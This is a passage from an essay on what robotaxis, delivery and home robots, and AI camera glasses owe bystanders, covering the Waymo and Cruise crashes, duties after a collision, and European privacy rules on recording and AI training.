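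The comparison starts when the child comes into view, which critics think is too late. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would already have slowed down, because a child stepping out between cars is an ordinary event at school drop-off. He also pointed out in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

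Waymo's figures support him. Under constant braking, v² = u² − 2ad, where u is the speed when braking begins, v the speed at impact, a the deceleration and d the distance covered. The robotaxi braked from 17 mph to 6 mph, so 2ad was about 17² − 6² = 253. A car that began braking at the same spot from any speed below √253, or 15.9 mph, would have stopped before it reached the girl. The modelled human braked from 17 mph to 14 mph, so 2ad was about 17² − 14² = 93, and a human who had already slowed to 9 mph would have stopped too, even with the slower reaction. The calculation is rough, since Waymo rounded the speeds and a slower car would have been further back when the girl ran out, but driving two miles an hour slower could have helped her as much as the robotaxi's faster reaction did.

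The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* infers that the car was probably speeding moments before. This doesn't follow, because a car can gently accelerate from 15 to 17 mph in well under 40 feet. Whether the car was speeding also matters less than it seems, because limits are maximums and reasonable care can require driving slower. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, opened an investigation with its *ODI Resume* (2026) to examine whether the car was cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time, with children about.

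Waymo has a reasonable case too. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* cites Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, who said that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many humans, and that a faster car would have hurt the girl more. *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* reports that police told Axios she crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. Where she crossed would count for more if she had been an adult. Children misjudge roads, which is why towns put low speed limits and crossing guards outside schools.

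Neither agency's document assigns fault, and in March 2026 the NTSB was still working out the probable cause. Its findings will apply well beyond one street, because NHTSA estimates that 3,067 cars ran the same driving system. If they all drive a little too fast past schools, that is a policy someone could have examined in advance.

Riggs is hopeful because one software update can fix every car, so the fleet shouldn't repeat an error. Waymo's record with school buses is less encouraging. KQED reports that by November 2025 the Austin school district had counted 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its buses that school year, though Riggs thinks the cars were not entirely at fault in all of them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case in January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over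 School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a recall query, a procedure for checking whether an earlier recall worked, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

### Predicting what people will do

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, pulled away from a traffic light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing ahead of them against her signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next ten seconds from an investigation that Cruise commissioned.

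She spent 2.6 seconds in the robotaxi's lane while the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software correctly predicted that she would be gone when it arrived. But oncoming traffic then stopped her in the next lane, and the Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph. The robotaxi's software had projected paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of the car, and the software stopped tracking her reliably during it. Immediate braking would have avoided hitting her, but the braking command came about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

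Cruise staff called the scenario an "insane hypothetical". Nobody could have predicted exactly where the woman would land, but the car didn't need to know that to recognise that a person stranded in the next lane with traffic coming towards her was in danger. She could just as easily have run back towards the robotaxi. Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken California's crosswalk rule, which requires drivers to take due care and to reduce speed or do whatever else is necessary to keep a pedestrian safe. The wording gives Cruise some room to argue, but a driver who accelerates towards someone, relying on a prediction, has no margin if the prediction is wrong.

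When the software could no longer classify what was in front of the car, it treated the object as a possible pedestrian and braked hard. That part of the design worked, and it is the right default for unidentified objects on a road, though it will cause some needless stops.

Small children are harder to predict, even for a slow machine. In July 2016 a Knightscope K5, a security robot that weighs about 300 pounds, was patrolling the Stanford Shopping Center in California when it knocked down a 16-month-old boy. His parents told a local television station that the robot hit his head, ran over his foot and kept going until his father pulled him clear. He had a swollen foot and no broken bones. Knightscope apologised but said that the robot had swerved to avoid the boy, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. The company also said that the robot's sensors had registered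 no vibration alert and that its motors had registered no obstacle.

Even if Knightscope's version is true, the robot relied on steering around a toddler, which works only if he keeps moving in the same direction. A robot that stopped several feet away from any small child would lose a few seconds of patrol time and would rarely need to guess where the child would go. The sensors registered nothing, but that doesn't help the company much, because if the parents are right, a 300-pound machine could roll over a child's foot without detecting it.

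### People who move or see differently

A machine can be safe for the average pedestrian and still be dangerous to a blind one. The House of Lords considered this problem in *Haley v. London Electricity Board* (1964). Workmen had dug a trench in a London pavement and guarded it with a long-handled hammer, which sighted people could easily see. John Haley, who was blind, missed the hammer with his stick, tripped and lost his hearing in the fall. The court heard that about one person in 500 was blind, and held that anyone who digs up a pavement should expect blind people to walk along it.

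The same reasoning applies to sidewalk robots that deliver food. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision people about robots they had used or encountered. As bystanders, participants worried that they would trip over a low robot, or that one would break their cane or confuse their guide dog. The interviews can't show how common such accidents are, because the researchers recruited through one organisation and favoured people who had encountered several kinds of robot. But they do show that the risks are foreseeable, and the duty of care depends on foreseeability. Some pedestrians may be unable to avoid a robot that signals its next move only with lights and relies on them to step around it.

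A delivery robot that stops in the wrong place can endanger people who use wheelchairs or mobility scooters. Emily Ackerman, then a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, described in a 2019 essay how she was crossing a busy road in her wheelchair when a Starship robot stopped on the kerb ramp she needed to get off the road. The lights were changing, and she got out of the traffic by forcing her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The university temporarily suspended its trial of the robots. In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who uses a mobility scooter, posted a video from West Hollywood in which a Serve Robotics delivery robot cut in front of him and stopped, and they collided.

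When a robot is unsure, engineers often treat stopping as the safe choice, and it usually is for a pedestrian who can step off the kerb and back on. But Ackerman needed the robot to move off the ramp, and a robot can't meet that need unless its designers have marked the ramp as a place to keep clear and trained it to recognise a wheelchair. The burden is small, and it is fair for the company to bear it because Ackerman was using the pavement before anyone ran deliveries on it.

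### Robots in the home

Home robots move more slowly than cars, but they work within reach of people who are asleep, frail or very young. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel sued the humanoid-robot company Figure for dismissing him as its head of product safety. He alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning one had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his account and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. The lawsuit describes a foreseeable risk, though it doesn't establish that a robot hurt anyone. A company that sells such robots to families would need to address that risk convincingly.

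The main international standard for robots that help people at home, ISO 13482, covers collisions among other hazards, but it dates from 2014, before companies were selling humanoid robots as housekeepers. Cutting the power makes a wheeled robot harmless but can make a two-legged one fall, perhaps onto the child it was stopped to protect. By 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively, but it covers industrial machines, not robots in homes. Until a home standard deals with falling, makers could meet much of the duty by keeping such robots light and weak, and by having them sit or crouch before small children come close.

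### After a collision

Under section 20001 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver involved in an accident that injures someone else must stop immediately, and a driver who leaves can go to prison. Section 20003 also requires reasonable assistance, including arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if the person clearly needs it. In *Ramos v. Pong* (2017), a California appeal court quoted an earlier ruling that these duties are "humanitarian acts" required of all drivers in such accidents, whether or not they were at fault.

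Strangers who only witness a crash generally have no such duty. Involvement also matters legally outside of road accidents. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person whose conduct has left someone hurt and helpless must take reasonable care to prevent further harm, even if the conduct was innocent. If a home robot knocks over an elderly guest, its user and deployer owe her care that they might not owe a stranger who fell by herself.

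The traffic statutes assume a driver who can get out and look, but nobody was in the car in San Francisco. It stopped with the woman beneath it, requested guidance from Cruise's remote staff in Arizona, and set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping, without waiting for an answer. The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over. The car dragged her 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph until a spinning wheel triggered a fault. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software didn't recognise them.

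Engineers call pulling over a "minimal risk condition". San Francisco officials had complained for months about robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines, and Koopman suspects that this pressure shaped the design. Cruise's own investigators accepted that an attentive human would have realised there had been an impact and checked before driving on.

The two crashes compare as follows.

| Duty | Who can perform it without a driver | Cruise, October 2023 | Waymo, January 2026 |
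|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | The car's software | Stopped 1.78 seconds after impact | Stopped almost immediately |
| Stay and avoid worsening the injury | Software holds the car still until a remote worker has checked | Moved off after 0.05 seconds, with the woman underneath | Stayed in its lane until a remote agent directed it to the kerb, then waited for police |
| Call for help | Remote staff | No sign that Cruise or its contractors called; a bystander rang 911 after about two minutes | A remote agent in Michigan called 911 |
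| Tell the regulator | The company | Left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA | Contacted NHTSA the same day |
| Tell the public | The company | Showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging | Published a blog post after five days, without video |

Waymo did better on every row except the first, where both cars stopped quickly. But its task was much easier because the girl got up and walked away. A person trapped under a car is hard for the car's sensors to detect, and the Santa Monica case doesn't show how a Waymo would have handled that.

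KQED reports that in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. A passer-by heard him screaming and called emergency services, and the car stayed on his foot until they lifted it. Waymo said that he had opened the door while the car was moving at 35 mph and tried to leave before it stopped. The Cruise car should have stayed still, but when the Waymo did so, it kept its weight on his foot. A human driver would have asked him what to do, or got out and looked.

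After a collision, a car should not move at all until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone who might be under it, is unambiguous. This is Koopman's rule, and it is better than "never move after a collision," which is too simple. In practice, the car holds still while a remote worker looks through its cameras and speaks to the people around it. That worker has to answer within seconds and needs a view of the wheels. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that companies should rehearse these responses and include alerting emergency services in every plan. Cruise's remote staff clearly knew that the car had hit someone, but they had no way of knowing that a bystander had already called for help.

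A remote agent in Michigan can call 911 and talk through a speaker, but she can't put pressure on a wound in California or wave traffic away from someone lying in the road. Cruise's local support workers took between 10 and 45 minutes to arrive, while the city's emergency crews arrived within eight. A company that removes the driver to save money also removes the person most likely to give first aid. Calling 911 is nearly all the company can still do, so it has a stronger duty than a human driver to call immediately.

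Bystanders are also owed a truthful account, since someone injured in the road may not know what the car did. Witnesses and the other driver can help explain an ordinary crash, but after a driverless crash the company holds nearly all the evidence, including video from every angle. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the time the company met regulators the next day, and it planned to show them the video without describing the dragging.

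Cruise and California regulators disagree about how much of the crash video Cruise showed them. The California DMV (2023), which licenses driverless cars, said that Cruise's video ended at the first stop and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown the complete video several times, but the California Highway Patrol backed the DMV. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise gave NHTSA video of the dragging the day after the crash, but left the dragging out of that day's written report and didn't correct the omission in its ten-day report. Its 30-day report did mention the dragging, as Koopman notes, but by then the DMV had suspended its permits. Cruise admitted submitting a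 false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA's *Consent Order* added a $1.5 million civil penalty. The injured woman survived and reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million.

Waymo was far more open, though its blog post was selective. Semafor notes that the wider public first learned of the crash from that post, while the company says it gave a local journalist the details the same day the crash happened. The post describes a "young pedestrian" who "suddenly" stepped out from behind a tall SUV. It doesn't mention the school, the most important fact in judging whether the car should have been going more slowly. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video. The company could blur the girl's face and still let people judge its claim about the human driver.

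The law is gradually giving companies the responsibilities of a driver. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), since 1 July 2026 California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic rule, and the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. The manufacturer must also help train emergency crews to deal with its vehicles. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. That would help a fire crew that needs a car to stay still while they free someone from under it, but only the software can keep the car from moving in the first twentieth of a second.

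## What is owed to people who are recorded and analysed

Most machines that see will take pictures of nearly everyone around them without ever touching anyone. Suppose a tourist in Brussels asks his smart glasses to translate a sign, which belongs to an addiction clinic, as a woman comes out of the door beneath it. The glasses capture her face and the clinic's name in the same image, although she hasn't noticed them and the tourist has barely noticed her.

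### One face in five steps

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) that a person still has privacy to lose in a public street. On her account, every social setting has norms about how information should move, and sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A doctor may tell a specialist about a patient's drinking but may not tell the patient's employer, although the fact is the same.

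Five facts describe a flow of information: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared (in confidence, say, or for payment). A change in any of them can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. Several of them change as the woman's face passes through the system.

Strangers in a street may glance at one another, so an image that the glasses capture and immediately discard adds little to the tourist's own glance. Interpreting the image can add much more. Translating the sign requires only its letters, but if the model also infers that a woman in her thirties is leaving an addiction clinic in tears, it has produced health information, which is subject to far stricter norms than faces are.

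A tourist who records a woman in the street may forget her by dinner, but the file remains, and someone could search it for her in ten years. Other people can also see her in the recording. If a contractor on another continent reviews the clip, she can't look back at the contractor or cross the road, as she could have with the tourist.

Training an AI model on the image is the use furthest from anything allowed on the street, because it has nothing to do with her, the sign or the tourist's trip. But it may also harm her least, since one image among billions barely affects a model. Someone who counts only harms will therefore worry about the contractor but not much about the training. One reply is that models sometimes memorise their training data. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that they could extract recognisable photographs of individual people from the image generator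 Stable Diffusion. A better reply is that the company has taken something she was entitled to refuse, whether or not she ends up worse off. This objection would remain even if engineers eventually prevented memorisation.

Contextual integrity is weak here because it relies on existing norms, and streets don't yet have settled norms for camera glasses. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, note that the terms for constant capture remain undefined. If people get used to the glasses, the violation might seem to disappear. Nissenbaum answers that a new flow of information must also serve the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. Cameras at a clinic's door would fail this test even if everyone got used to the glasses, because a clinic exists to treat people and fewer will come if they expect to be recorded.

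### The people who look at the pictures

Companies often pay people to check how an AI system interpreted an image or to label the objects in it. In 2026 Swedish journalists reported that subcontractors working for Meta in Kenya had reviewed highly sensitive footage from its smart glasses, according to Politis' *Europe Sounds Alarm Over Smart Glasses*. CW Pakistan names the contractor as Sama and adds that the footage came from users in Europe and included intimate moments of people who had not consented. Unlike the wearers, the other people in the footage had no terms of service to read.

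In an earlier case, such pictures travelled further. In December 2022 Eileen Guo reported in *MIT Technology Review* that she had obtained 15 screenshots from test versions of a Roomba robot vacuum. One showed a woman on a toilet, and another a child lying on a hallway floor. The vacuum's maker, iRobot, had sent footage to Scale AI, a data-labelling company, and gig workers in Venezuela had posted the images in online groups.

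iRobot replied that these were modified robots, that customers' vacuums didn't work this way, and that the testers had agreed in writing to share video. It also said that it had asked testers to keep anything sensitive, including children, out of the robot's way. That made the user responsible for protecting everyone else at home. And even perfectly valid consent from the testers would not have stopped a worker from posting a screenshot.

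Robots also learn from labelled footage to tell a toddler from a heap of towels, so bystanders as a group gain something from it. That is a reason to collect such footage from paid adults who know what will happen to it, with few reviewers and strict controls on copying, but only a weak reason to collect it from passers-by.

### Why consent fails in a street

Consent would make most of these flows acceptable. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and these conditions are very hard to meet on a public street.

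People can't give informed consent to being recorded if they don't know about the camera. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports a survey by HateAid, a German nonprofit, in which 61% of adults did not correctly recognise the light on Meta's glasses as a recording signal and 65% could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Soares that a bystander who does notice must go up to the wearer and ask them to delete the footage.

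Asking also takes some courage. In KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, the privacy advocate Calli Schroeder points out that a person may not feel safe confronting a stranger and a worker may not want to confront a boss. Negotiating can also be impractical for the wearer. One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees said that at a tourist site he might have to negotiate with a hundred people and would miss the moment he wanted to capture.

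The woman has to use the street to reach the clinic, and putting up with something unavoidable isn't agreeing to it. So going outside doesn't count as consent to being recorded and analysed, though some people argue that it does. She did accept glances, but she knew about those and could return them.

Children can't consent to being recorded, and their parents can decide for them only if they know about the recording. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) describes an incident at a spray pool on Boston Common in August 2026. Witnesses told police that a man had recorded children with a phone and with camera sunglasses, and some said he had followed a family who were changing their children behind towels. He has pleaded not guilty to 69 further charges of photographing children. The towels were a sensible precaution, but the parents couldn't have known that a pair of sunglasses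 might be recording their children.

Even a well-informed parent can't settle everything on a child's behalf. A toddler whose face goes into a training set may object as an adult, when it will be hard to remove her from the models trained on it. Devices therefore have to protect people by default, especially children.

### What Europe's privacy regulators said

On 13 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its first statement on smart glasses. The *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) uses a broad definition, under which glasses that capture, store or "otherwise process" information about an identifiable person are processing personal data. This covers the woman's face even if the glasses keep the image for only a second. Bitkom's *Leitfaden zu smarten Technologien wie Smart Glasses* (2026), a guide from the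 German digital industry association, stresses the difference between using a camera and making a recording. That difference matters morally, as the step from glance to file shows, but the law applies to the glasses in both cases.

The board notes that the GDPR exempts a wearer's purely personal or household activities, such as sending a photo to one friend or using the glasses for personal translation in a private context. The exemption is narrow and ends when a wearer posts the footage on a public account or uses the glasses for professional or political purposes. The board cites *Ryneš* (2014), in which a Czech man had fixed a camera under the eaves of his house after someone broke his windows. The EU's highest court held that the exemption didn't apply because the camera also covered the footpath, even though the footage had helped police identify two suspects.

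It is unclear how this applies to the tourist, since a busy pavement isn't obviously a private context. *Smart glasses*, from Luxembourg's data protection regulator, the CNPD, warns that a wearer who films passers-by is likely to fall under the GDPR and could have serious difficulty showing a legal basis for the filming.

The company's position is clearer. A maker or AI provider that decides why and how personal data is processed is a "controller" under the GDPR, which applies to it even when the wearer is exempt. In the board's example, which is close to the tourist's request, a provider answers a question about the surroundings by analysing an image from the glasses in which other people appear. The company translating the sign is therefore responsible for how it uses the image of the woman's face.

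The company can't hand that responsibility to the tourist wearing the glasses. The EDPB writes that controllers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own obligations, including the duty to inform bystanders. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ notes that Meta's guidelines ask users to make it clear when they are recording, which puts the onus on the user. The doorbell vendors in Liu and colleagues' study did much the same in their disclaimers. The wearer may be liable too, since a company and its customer can both be at fault. *DSGVO-Falle Smart Glasses* (heise online, 2026) reports that German regulators said in September 2026 that users are liable when they film others, and that a light doesn't inform people adequately.

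A controller also may not reuse the data it has collected for a purpose incompatible with the original one, as the EDPB explains in its press release. This rule is close to a legal version of contextual integrity.

The board wants smart glasses to have indicator lights that people can see in many lighting conditions, and it also suggests shutter sounds, spoken commands, phone alerts and frames that look different from ordinary ones. Reuter (2026) reports in *Smartbrillen sind „hohes Risiko für Grundrechte und Freiheiten“* that the board wants the signal to last long enough for people to understand that an AI assistant may be processing the images. The indicator should be very hard to disable, and the glasses should not record while it is covered. According to SmarterArticles, the board warns in its footnotes that people with visual impairments may not see an LED and that others could mistake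 a white one for a reflection.

The board is just as doubtful about consent, because a maker would find it hard to get valid consent from a bystander it has no relationship with, and consent obtained after the recording doesn't count.

Companies are then left with "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) require that the company pursue a legitimate interest, that the processing be necessary for that interest, and that the rights of the people concerned not outweigh it. A company that wants to train a translation model on the tourist's image easily meets the first condition. Necessity is harder to show, because a model can learn to read a sign with the woman's face blurred. The third condition is harder still, since she doesn't expect her image to be used this way. According to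 the IoT M2M Council's *EU EDPB tightens IoT data collection clause*, the board gives commercial innovation very little weight by itself.

The board concludes that legitimate interest would be "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for AI training on bystanders. This falls short of a ban, and Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, notes that the statement binds no particular company. The board's reasoning also has a gap, because it ties the difficulty partly to the poor indicators on today's glasses. A maker might therefore argue that a brighter light makes training easier to justify. But a bystander who sees the light still has no way to refuse, and the objection to training on her face should rest mainly on that.

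### The reform, and the American contrast

Eight days later, on 21 October, the EU's member states agreed their position on a reform of the GDPR. Soares reports that the reform would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. The European Commission had paired this with an unconditional right to object, which the member states removed. People would still have the existing right to object in Article 21, but a company can sometimes continue despite an objection. Sardeli fears that companies could go on training "without obstacles".

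That is a little too strong, because the Commission's proposal kept the balancing test and the member states would leave the right to object roughly as it is now. That right is also less useful to bystanders than it sounds. Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid told Soares that the first hurdle is knowing that someone filmed you, and the campaigner Theresia Crone added that it is very hard to prove that a company trained on your data. A customer can switch off the setting, but the woman outside the clinic would never learn that she had anything to object to. She depends on a rule about what companies may do when nobody objects, and the reform would weaken that rule by making legitimate interest easier to invoke.

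A court may decide some of this sooner. On 26 November Dutch groups asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and to bar the company from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares expects a ruling by 24 December. The Dutch regulator has already advised consumers to hold off on buying AI camera glasses for general use.

American law mostly starts from the opposite default. The United States has no general federal privacy statute, and under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* photographing someone on a public street is ordinarily not an invasion of privacy. But Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face geometry, and some states, including California, require everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. The woman might have a claim in Illinois if the company computed a faceprint from her picture,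 but probably not if it only kept the picture.

### What wearers and bystanders will accept

Laws can set minimum protections, but much depends on what wearers will tolerate. Wang and colleagues surveyed 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses and 293 bystanders in China. Each person considered six scenes: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

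Bystanders were more worried than people wearing camera glasses, with average concern of 5.07 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale. They also wanted significantly more control over sharing, and more prior consent, than wearers were willing to give. The gaps were largest among strangers in a gym, at 1.04 points for sharing and 0.81 for consent. Between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would respond to the glasses in some way, most often by avoiding the camera. Only 10% to 15% would accept the recording, except at work, where 35% would. Workers may accept it more often because they find it harder to object.

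Wearers' and bystanders' averages are about half a point apart, although Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as structurally incompatible. Wearers rated the reasonableness of recording at 5.92 when travelling with companions but only 4.17 among strangers in a gym. The results suggest that many wearers would accept cameras that switch off in changing rooms but would resist asking permission in a street. More worryingly, wearers who were more familiar with the glasses were less concerned about privacy, while bystanders' concern stayed high. If familiarity lowers wearers' concern, the gap will grow as the glasses spread.

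The surveys asked about imagined scenes, and more than 80% of respondents had a degree. The researchers also explained the recording light beforehand, so real bystanders will probably understand it less well. Other surveys had similar results, though. Bitkom reports that 43% of Germans aged 16 and over have used smart glasses or would like to, while 76% don't want others to record them with a pair. In France, 67% of the 2,128 adults in a survey for CNIL's *Smart glasses* saw a risk to privacy. The German figures resemble those from surveys on self-driving cars, where people wanted other people's cars to be more considerate than their own.

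In a second study, Wang and colleagues interviewed 20 people in pairs, each with a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. They rated twelve protective technologies and found a trade-off in each of four approaches.

| Approach | Technologies | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Tell bystanders | Coloured light ring; sounds; outward-facing display; broadcast to nearby phones | Visibility against disruption |
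| Let bystanders refuse | Hand gestures; wearable markers; app that broadcasts preferences; permission requests by phone | Empowerment against burden |
| Protect automatically | Face blurring; shut-off in sensitive places | Protection against the wearer's freedom |
| Trace misuse later | Watermarks that identify the device; matching of uploaded faces to registered people | Accountability against exposure |

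Noticeable signals are awkward for everyone and don't let anyone refuse. One wearer asked, "I know, but can I stop it?" Permission requests let people refuse, and wearers rated them 5.8 out of 7 for privacy but only 2.6 for usability. Several interviewees also thought it unfair to make the person in the picture responsible for protecting their own privacy. People would have to provide a scan of their face for face matching to protect it.

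The interviewees preferred automatic protection. Shut-off in sensitive places scored highest for privacy, with 6.8 from the researchers and designers and 6.0 from the wearers. In public spaces, most settled for a visible light. But the interviewees included no ordinary bystanders, and a light is easier to accept when you are the one wearing the glasses. In the survey, only 41.3% of bystanders thought current lights were sufficient.

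### Lights, redaction and local processing

A recording light helps bystanders only if it is bright, intact and familiar to them. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* reports that the regulator took the glasses apart and found the light often too dim for people nearby to notice. Meta designed the glasses to stop recording when someone tapes over the light, but SmarterArticles reports that a hobbyist was charging $60 in 2025 to disable the light inside the frame. By July 2026 Meta was reportedly updating the glasses to switch off the camera after such tampering. Manufacturers can make cheating harder in this way, which will deter casual voyeurs more than determined ones.

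Google's glasses, which go on sale on 10 December 2026, have more safeguards. Google announced them in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026), and *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes each one. Sensors should block the camera if someone covers or tampers with the light. When a wearer asks Gemini, Google's AI assistant, about a scene, the glasses should redact bystanders' faces before Gemini processes the image, and Google does not use these images to train AI. Pogorelec cautions that several of these features are design intentions that others should test.

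Redaction would help the woman outside the clinic a good deal. Gemini could translate the sign without receiving her face, and nobody could train a model on it. Google's policy also weakens any rival's argument that it needs to train on bystanders, since Google sells a similar product without doing so.

The protection has two large gaps. It applies only to requests to Gemini, as KSL notes, so a wearer's ordinary photos and videos still show every face. People can also be identified by things other than their faces. If a man asks his glasses which exit the woman in the green coat took, the coat is enough to pick her out. Redaction therefore can't replace a policy against tracking strangers.

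Processing images on the glasses or robot and then discarding them removes most of the later steps, because no file is left to steal or for a contractor to watch. The robot tutor that Nilgar and colleagues built worked this way. But local processing doesn't limit what the user learns. A device could still identify a stranger to its user without sending her picture anywhere.

Facial recognition therefore needs separate limits. Google told CNN that it has no plans to add facial recognition, and its app store bans apps that use the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time. Meta's position is less reassuring. Rijo reports that Hamburg's regulator found empty database tables for faces in Meta's app, and that in June 2026 *WIRED* and a digital-rights group had reported that a recognition feature briefly existed. Even if a maker leaves facial recognition out, users can run it with other software.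 In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, streamed video from Meta's glasses to their own software, which ran strangers' faces through a public search engine and returned names and some home addresses. The law has to cover such search engines too, because the glasses only supplied the images.

### Blind users and the right to film

Some users have strong reasons to want the information that these protections withhold. In 2023 Jonathan Mosen, who is blind, told *The New York Times* about an app that used an OpenAI model to describe images. The app had described people's faces to him but then stopped for privacy reasons. He thought he should have the same access to information as a sighted person.

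His argument is persuasive as far as it goes. A sighted person can see who has come into the room and whether they are smiling without asking permission. If the glasses do not give a blind person this information, he bears the whole burden of a protection that sighted people never have to respect. Bitkom similarly argues that accessibility should be a binding test for rules on smart glasses, and the EDPB lists disability aid among the uses of such glasses.

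Sighted people recognise people they know, but they can't read a stranger's name off her face. Equal access therefore supports glasses that name a blind user's friends and colleagues, but not glasses that name strangers. The glasses can describe strangers in general terms, for example as a man who is standing two metres away and looks annoyed. Microsoft's Seeing AI app already lets users teach it the faces of people they know. Such a system stores face data, which someone could steal, so it should keep the data on the device and delete a friend's data when the friend asks. With these limits, a blind user gets nearly everything he asks for and a stranger at a clinic loses almost no privacy, so redacting every face for every user is broader than necessary.

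The right to film in public protects people who hold the powerful to account. In 2020 Darnella Frazier, aged 17, filmed a Minneapolis police officer kneeling on George Floyd's neck, and her video discredited the first police account of his death. American appeal courts have recognised a right to film police in public. In *Buivids* (2019), a man had filmed officers in a Latvian police station and put the video on YouTube. The EU's highest court held that data-protection law applied to him but that he might qualify for its exemption for journalism.

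Glasses could be safer than a phone for someone like Frazier, since an officer is less likely to notice them and order her to stop. A loud shutter sound or an automatic shut-off would remove that advantage, and a government that could require shut-offs in "sensitive places" might include police stations. These risks are a serious objection to compulsory shut-offs, but not to those confined to toilets and changing rooms, where footage serves no public interest.

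The objection also gives the companies little support. Frazier's right to record an officer doesn't give the maker of her device a right to train on the faces of the people standing beside her. It also doesn't entitle a man to film women for his own amusement, although Irish law apparently makes it hard to stop him. Rules can let a witness film while strictly limiting what the company does with the footage.

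### When privacy hides danger

Suppose the woman sits down on the clinic steps, and one side of her face begins to droop. This is a common symptom of a stroke, and she needs an ambulance quickly. The tourist is still looking at the sign and asks his glasses when the clinic closes. If the glasses redact her face before the assistant sees the image, the assistant can answer his question but cannot notice the droop.

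Her interests now conflict, because the redaction that protects her from exposure also removes the evidence that she needs help. Other safeguards can also make it harder to tell when someone needs help. Local processing relies on the smaller models that did worse in Jindal and colleagues' tests, and a home robot that deletes everything at midnight can't detect that an elderly neighbour has been losing weight for a month.

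The conflict between redacting faces and spotting emergencies is limited, because many emergencies are visible without a face, including a toddler at a pool gate, a man lying in the road and smoke under a door. Engineers could also have the device check the whole image for signs of danger, then redact the faces, and only then send anything to a larger model or a company's servers. The device would keep nothing if it found no signs of danger. European law leaves some room for this, because the GDPR permits processing that is necessary to protect someone's life, even without consent.

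But that provision is better suited to an emergency that has already begun than to a constant search for one. To catch one stroke, the glasses would have to examine every passing face for signs of illness. A system that can detect the droop can probably also detect that a woman leaving an addiction clinic has been crying, the inference she had most reason to resent. A partial answer is to restrict the check's output, so that the glasses could tell the tourist that the woman on the steps may need medical help but could not report, store or sell anything else about her. The check's error rate is a further problem.

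Most people would probably accept this arrangement if they had to choose before knowing whether they would be the woman with the secret or the woman with the stroke. They would have good reason to refuse if the company also kept the unredacted images to improve its products, since safety would then be an excuse for collecting them. A woman in hiding from a violent former partner might reasonably refuse even the limited version, because she has more to lose if someone misuses it. Exempting her would be hard, because the glasses would first have to recognise her face.

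## Helping a stranger in danger

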